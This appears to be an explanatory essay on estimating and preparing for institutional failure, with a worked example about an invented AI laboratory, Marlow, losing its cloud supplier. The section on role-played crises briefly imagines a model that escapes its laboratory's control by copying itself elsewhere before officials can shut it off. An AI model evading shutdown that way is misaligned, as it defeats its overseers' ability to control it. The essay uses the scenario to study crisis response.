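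Financial authorities have usually relied on having time to talk. In 1907 the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain a panic. In 2023 the American government had a weekend to decide whether to guarantee Silicon Valley Bank's deposits. In a faster crisis, an AI system might sell a bank's assets before the bank's chief executive could answer a call from the head of the Federal Reserve.

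Danielsson and Uthemann's main proposal is that authorities should run their own AI systems, linked directly to banks' systems. An authority could ask each bank's system how it would respond to a shock, combine the answers, send the result back and ask again. This could reveal whether responses that look sensible separately would cause a crisis together. Banks would try to manipulate the process, for instance by claiming that disaster will follow unless the government helps them. The authority could detect some of this by asking several banks the same question and varying the wording.

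They also want central banks to set up emergency support that starts automatically under published rules. A central bank's promise to buy an asset once its price has fallen by a certain amount limits what an institution can lose by staying. In the example, if that loss is limited to 20 units, running is better only if the chance of a crisis exceeds one in three. As with deposit insurance, the promise may cost nothing if everyone believes it. But a badly designed promise would encourage banks to take more risk, because they would expect a rescue.

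Danielsson and Uthemann are sceptical of a "kill switch" that would turn off a dangerous AI system. Stopping one system could leave trades half finished, and other systems might react unpredictably. They think authorities will probably have to use private companies' AI because building their own would cost too much. The authorities would then depend on the same few suppliers as the banks and have the same blind spots.

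### What role-played crises can find

In a role-played crisis, organisers choose a situation and give each player a part, such as the president or the head of a laboratory. They release news in rounds, the players decide what to do, and a referee or a set of rules determines the result. Afterwards everyone discusses what went wrong.

In an invented exercise, eight players learn at 9 a.m. that a laboratory has lost control of a model running on a cloud company's computers. The player acting as national security adviser wants to cut the model off, but the cloud company's lawyer asks which law allows it, and nobody knows. They find an answer at 11.40, after the model has copied itself elsewhere. The organisers have a legal question to settle and a rough decision time of two hours and 40 minutes, which they can compare with the damage time.

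Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018, applies this method to competition over advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) covers 43 games over four years and is based on an expert interviewer's conversations with the game's three senior facilitators. The facilitators reported that races to build AI were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. They also reported that cybersecurity mattered a great deal and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

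These are patterns that three people noticed, so they are weaker evidence than a count of how often each agreement failed and why. The game's stated aim is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk from AI, which may have influenced the situations players faced. The AI 2027 team ran about 25 exercises while preparing its scenario. If a government responds the same way in those exercises and in the scenario, the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the exercises helped shape the scenario.

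Exercises with real officials are more informative about government. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic with 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. Officials were unsure who was in charge, and the country could not produce enough protective equipment and medicines. Covid-19 arrived within months, before these weaknesses had been fixed, and exposed similar problems.

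Most players in AI exercises are not the officials who would make the decisions in a real crisis. A researcher playing the president cannot lose an election or be sued over a decision, and may understand AI much better than a real president would. Players also know that a crisis is coming, whereas real officials may spend the first days deciding whether anything serious has happened, as OpenAI's staff did in 2026. Exercises therefore probably make the response look faster than it would be.

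Organisers can also intervene in an exercise to get the result they expect. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise with about 13,500 participants, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. The final result therefore gave little evidence of whether the fleet would have survived, though there were practical reasons to continue such an expensive exercise.

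The results of a game depend on the shock and instructions the organisers chose, so seven halts of a dangerous model in ten games do not imply a 70% chance of a real halt. Different instructions might have produced three halts or ten. Running the same game 100 times would measure that game more precisely, but would not make it a better guide to a real government. A single game can still show that a plan depends on a phone number nobody has or a legal power that does not exist, and the planner can quickly check either.

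## Writing the estimate and preparing to be wrong

Exercises do not produce a probability that an institution will fail, so a planner has to estimate one. The example here is Marlow, an invented AI laboratory with 400 staff, a safety team of 30 and one cloud supplier. Its figures are all illustrative.

### The question and the comparison cases

The planner relies on Marlow to keep its safety team at work and its model weights secure. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The shock is a government order that cuts Marlow off from its supplier. She writes:

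> Suppose that during 2027 a government order stops Marlow's only cloud supplier from serving it for 90 days. From the first day of the order until 30 days after it ends, will Marlow keep every copy of its weights on machines that an outside auditor has approved, and will at least 20 members of the safety team stay and complete a full set of tests every fortnight?

The answer is no if either condition is not met. The question covers an extra 30 days because people who stay through a crisis may leave once it is over. If a court suspends the order after a week, nobody scores the question, because Marlow would have faced a much milder shock.

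The planner knows of no AI laboratory that has lost its only cloud supplier this way, so she looks for companies that suddenly lost an essential supplier. In April 2018 the US government barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped, and it recovered only after the government lifted the ban in July. Parler, a social network, was offline for about five weeks after Amazon stopped hosting it in January 2021. Huawei, another Chinese equipment maker, lost many of its American suppliers in May 2019 but kept operating, helped by stockpiled parts and temporary licences.

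Two of the three companies stopped, so Laplace's rule would give the next such company a 60% chance of stopping. That is probably too high for Marlow, because it could stop selling its products for three months and still do what the planner needs. Three famous cases are also a poor sample. The planner treats 60% as a reason not to be complacent and looks at the laboratory itself.

### Structure, staff and cash

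Marlow owns a secure server room that can store the weights and run safety tests, though only slowly. In a rehearsal, engineers took 60 hours to move the weights there. If the order came with less notice than that, someone might save time by putting a copy on an unapproved machine. The planner gives this a 10% chance.

In an anonymous survey, seven members of the safety team say they would leave soon after such an order, reducing the team to 23. Five others say they would follow once nine had gone. If rivals hired away two more people, those five would leave too, the team would shrink to 16, and Marlow would fail. She puts the chance of this at 20%, counting only people who leave while Marlow can still pay them.

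Without its supplier, Marlow cannot serve customers, so its income stops. Its cash would cover wages and other unavoidable bills for 105 days if customers waited for their refunds, but for only 70 days if they demanded them at once. She thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the money runs out too soon, even if the weights are safe and the team has stayed.

Each figure assumes that the earlier problems have not happened, so she can multiply the chances of avoiding them. The probability that Marlow holds is 0.90 × 0.80 × 5/6 = 0.60, so its conditional failure probability is 40%. That could be as low as 20% if the move goes as well as the rehearsal and rivals are not hiring, or as high as 70% if Marlow is more like ZTE than she thinks.

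She puts the chance of the order at 10% and the chance that Marlow fails during the year without one at 2%. The total is

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.040 + 0.018 = 0.058, or 5.8%.

If the 40% ranges from 20 to 70%, the total ranges from 3.8 to 8.8%. She should report both the 40% and the total.

### What would reverse the decision

The planner could pay another institute to stand ready to guard the weights and employ the safety team. This costs 2 units, and she would lose 60 if Marlow failed and nobody took over, so it is worth buying if the total chance of failure is above 2/60, or 3.3%. For the same price, she could instead buy a second cloud contract, which would help only if the order came.

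| Chance of failure if the order comes | Total chance of failure | Expected loss avoided by the standby institute | Expected loss avoided by a second cloud contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.8% | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 8.8% | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The standby institute is worth its price across the whole range, so the planner need not spend another month refining the 40% estimate. The second contract is worth its price only if that figure is above 33%.

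An error in her estimate of the chance of the order could reverse the decision. If the chance of failure given the order is 40%, the standby institute is worthwhile only if the chance of the order is at least 3.5%. If the chance of failure is 20%, that threshold rises to 7.4%, which is uncomfortably close to her estimate of 10%. She should ask a lawyer which laws allow such an order and how often governments have used them.

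The table also assumes that the standby institute always works. To be worth 2 units, it has to prevent at least 57% of the expected loss at the central estimate and at least 88% at the lowest estimate. An institute that rents its computers from the same supplier might prevent very little, so she should rehearse a handover before she pays for a full year.

### Tripwires

An estimate written in January may be badly out of date by June. A tripwire is an observable event, named in advance, that obliges the planner to revise the estimate or act. It should specify who watches for the event and how soon the action must follow. Marlow might have three:

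- An official threatens in writing to restrict Marlow or its supplier. Engineers begin moving the weights to the server room the same day.
- Four members of the safety team resign within 30 days. The planner repeats the survey within a week, and the standby institute prepares employment contracts.
- Cash falls below 100 days of unavoidable bills. Marlow borrows everything its credit line allows within two days, before bad news gives the lender a reason to refuse.

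Suppose a written threat comes before 80% of such orders, but officials also make threats in 10% of years without an order. After a threat, the chance of the order is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, and the total chance of failure rises from 5.8% to about 20%. More than half of these threats would be false alarms, but moving the weights costs little. In Anthropic's case, the ban came three days after the threat, barely longer than the 60 hours Marlow's engineers need.

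A tripwire is unreliable if the people it would embarrass can adjust the measurement. IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, had to keep its capital above a fixed ratio to count as "well capitalized", and falling below that ratio would trigger intervention by its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) found that the OTS had let IndyMac record $18 million received in May 2008 as though it had arrived by 31 March, which allowed the bank to report that it was still well capitalized. The inspector general thought the OTS should have intervened in May, but it did so only on 1 July, ten days before it closed the bank. Marlow's finance chief should therefore not decide whether cash has fallen below 100 days.

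### Assuming that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. The psychologist Gary Klein made the method popular. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has gone badly wrong. Working alone, each person then writes down possible causes, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one cause at a time until the list is complete, and the leader uses it to improve the plan. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) adds a step in which the team judges which causes are at all likely.

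At Marlow, one engineer might write that the decryption keys for the weights were in the supplier's key service, so the copy in the server room was useless. The planner could check this in an afternoon. If it were true, it would change her estimate more than any further reading about ZTE would.

The evidence for premortems is encouraging but thin. In the 1989 experiment that supporters usually cite, people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, although Klein described the result as a better ability to identify reasons "correctly".

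Collins also reviews a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which is better evidence because it did assess quality. They gave 101 experienced managers and engineers, in small teams, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed. Expert judges, who did not know which method each team had used, found that the premortem teams listed more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams also found more of the surprises that had disrupted the real project.

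A premortem reliably makes people less confident. In a 2010 study of 178 students assessing a plan for a flu lockdown, it reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but those who did one blamed their imagined failures more on luck and other things outside their control, and did no more than the others to improve their results. A team at Marlow might blame all its imagined failures on the government, so the planner can ask each person for at least one cause that Marlow could have prevented.

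The team does not need a long meeting. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found no significant difference in confidence between students who did the exercise in groups and those who did it alone, though a study of only 43 participants could have missed a modest difference. McDermott (2023) suggests that participants spend the last two minutes writing down what they could do to reduce the chance of a fiasco, and expects the session to give them early-warning signs. The team can use some of those signs as tripwires.

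Imagining only failure may push the estimated probability of failure too high. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a paper on forecasting by language models, includes a prompt that avoids this. The model is told to imagine that the consensus forecast was much too high and explain why, then to imagine that it was much too low. Marlow's planner can do the same by asking the team to imagine that the laboratory survived all 90 days and explain how. If the team easily thinks of good reasons, such as customers having agreed to wait for refunds, her estimate may be too high.

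### Scoring the estimate

At the end of 2027, an estimate of a 5.8% chance of failure will get a Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) of 0.003 if Marlow has held and 0.89 if it has failed. Neither score would show whether the estimate was good, because a careless estimate of 1% would score better if Marlow held, and a wild one of 50% would score better if it failed.

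Suppose another analyst had put Marlow's chance of failure at 2% rather than 5.8%. If Marlow survived, that would favour the 2% estimate by only 1.04 to 1, because both analysts expected it to survive. If it failed, that would favour the 5.8% estimate by 2.9 to 1, which is some evidence but far from proof.

Adding more cases separates the two forecasts very slowly. If 5.8% were exactly right, it would score better than 2% by an average of 0.0014 points per case, and that gap would take about 600 independent cases to reach twice its standard error. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking before any results arrive whether the expected amount of data could separate two forecasts, and the data expected for Marlow clearly could not.

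The planner can learn faster by scoring the parts of the estimate she can test often. She can forecast whether engineers will finish the next rehearsal within 72 hours, how many of the safety team will resign each quarter, and how much cash Marlow will have at the end of each month. Repeated bad scores would show that she misunderstands the laboratory, though good scores would not prove that 5.8% is right.

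She should also keep forecasts of rare failures separate from her other forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time and 50 that are even bets. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but can only guess at the even bets scores about 0.125 overall, where lower is better. One who knows nothing special about the rare events but is moderately good at the even bets scores about 0.10 and appears more skilled.

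The Brier score can rank a forecast that denies a risk above one that overstates it. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of zero gets a better average score than a forecast of 25%, as *The problem with the Brier score* shows. A planner would usually prefer the 25% forecast, because it would at least lead her to prepare. Logarithmic scoring would also rank the 25% forecast higher.

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that this rewards forecasters who always predict calamity, because nobody checks the false alarms. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the probability stated, not by what happened. A forecaster who had given each of 200 institutions a 4 to 8% chance of failing could check whether roughly 12 of them had failed.

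### Faults to look for in a draft

A colleague who reviews the estimate can find five common faults without knowing much about Marlow.

| Fault | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the organisation and not the function | The evidence is about revenue, investors or reputation | Marlow raised money last month, but its safety team has nowhere to run tests |
| Counting calm years as tests | The draft gives an age but names no shock | Six years with one supplier, none of them with a long interruption |
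| Using only collapses as comparisons | Every case ended badly | Leaving out Huawei raises the figure from Laplace's rule from 60% to 75% |
| Adding the same weakness twice | One fact, if it changed, would remove two of the listed risks | Unpaid wages appear under both staff and cash |
| Treating survival of a softened shock as proof | The draft does not say how much of the shock arrived | Anthropic survived a ban that a court had largely suspended |

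The double counting is the hardest to see, because each entry looks reasonable by itself. If the only serious risk to Marlow were a 20% chance of missing payroll, a planner who listed it under both headings and added the entries would report 40%. Paying one month's wages into a protected account would remove both entries, which shows they were the same risk.

### Whom to tell first

Publishing a weakness the planner has found may cause the run she is worried about. On 26 June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer wrote to IndyMac's regulators that the bank could fail, and the letter became public. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion in the next 11 business days, according to the Office of Thrift Supervision's *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008). The OTS called the run the immediate cause of the closure and complained that the letter had taken away the time IndyMac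 needed to recover. The New York Sun's *Schumer Denies Remarks Caused IndyMac’s Failure* reports his reply that everything in the letter was already public.

The OTS had a motive to blame the senator, since it had rated IndyMac satisfactory until early 2008. The inspector general concluded that the run affected when IndyMac failed but that reckless lending was the underlying cause. In March the federal deposit insurer had already calculated that the bank needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion of new investment to survive. An OTS official said the senator's letter had deterred a potential investor, but the head of the investment firm denied it. The letter probably made IndyMac fail sooner but did not cause the failure.

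Deposit insurance did not stop the run on IndyMac, which stated that over 96% of its roughly $19 billion in deposits were insured, according to American Banker's *IndyMac Schumer Letter Led to Deposit Hit*. That left less than about $760 million uninsured, so at least $500 million of the withdrawals must have been insured money. Marlow's customers and engineers don't have even the protection those depositors had.

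Auditors face this problem regularly because they must warn investors when they doubt a company will survive the next year. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* found that companies with such a warning went bankrupt more often than distressed companies without one, and took this as confirmation that warnings help to cause failure. But auditors see confidential documents, so they may be warning about the weaker companies. *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (2021) treats telling these two explanations apart as the central difficulty.

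Fear of causing a failure can also distort the assessment. In an experiment reported in *Going-concern judgments*, this fear led people playing auditors to issue fewer warnings, and people playing clients to change auditors more often. The planner should therefore write down her estimate and date it before she considers whom to tell. Otherwise she may talk herself into a lower number because the higher one would be awkward to publish.

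The planner has good reason to tell Marlow before publishing. If Marlow then moved its decryption keys and agreed refund terms with customers, the chance of failure with an order might fall from 40% to 25%, and the total to 4.3%. If the planner published immediately and alarmed customers and staff, the chance of failure without an order might rise from 2% to 5%, and the total to 8.5%.

But an institution may use the time to hide the problem or pressure the assessor. IndyMac's managers had a history of not fixing what examiners found, and the OTS kept accepting their assurances. The people who rely on the institution also remain exposed while it stays silent, and insiders who know of the weakness can leave first. Security researchers deal with a similar conflict by giving a software company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it.

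The planner could give Marlow 30 days to move the keys. She could tell an outside auditor at the same time, so that someone else can check the repair. If Marlow does nothing, she should warn the organisations that depend on it, and a regulator if one has the power to act. When she publishes, she can describe the weakness and how to fix it but leave out details that would help a thief. If officials threaten the order during those 30 days, she should not wait for the deadline.

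Marlow may then hold because of her warning, which would make her first estimate look too high. She should keep her estimates from before the warning and after the repair, but score only the second against what happens.
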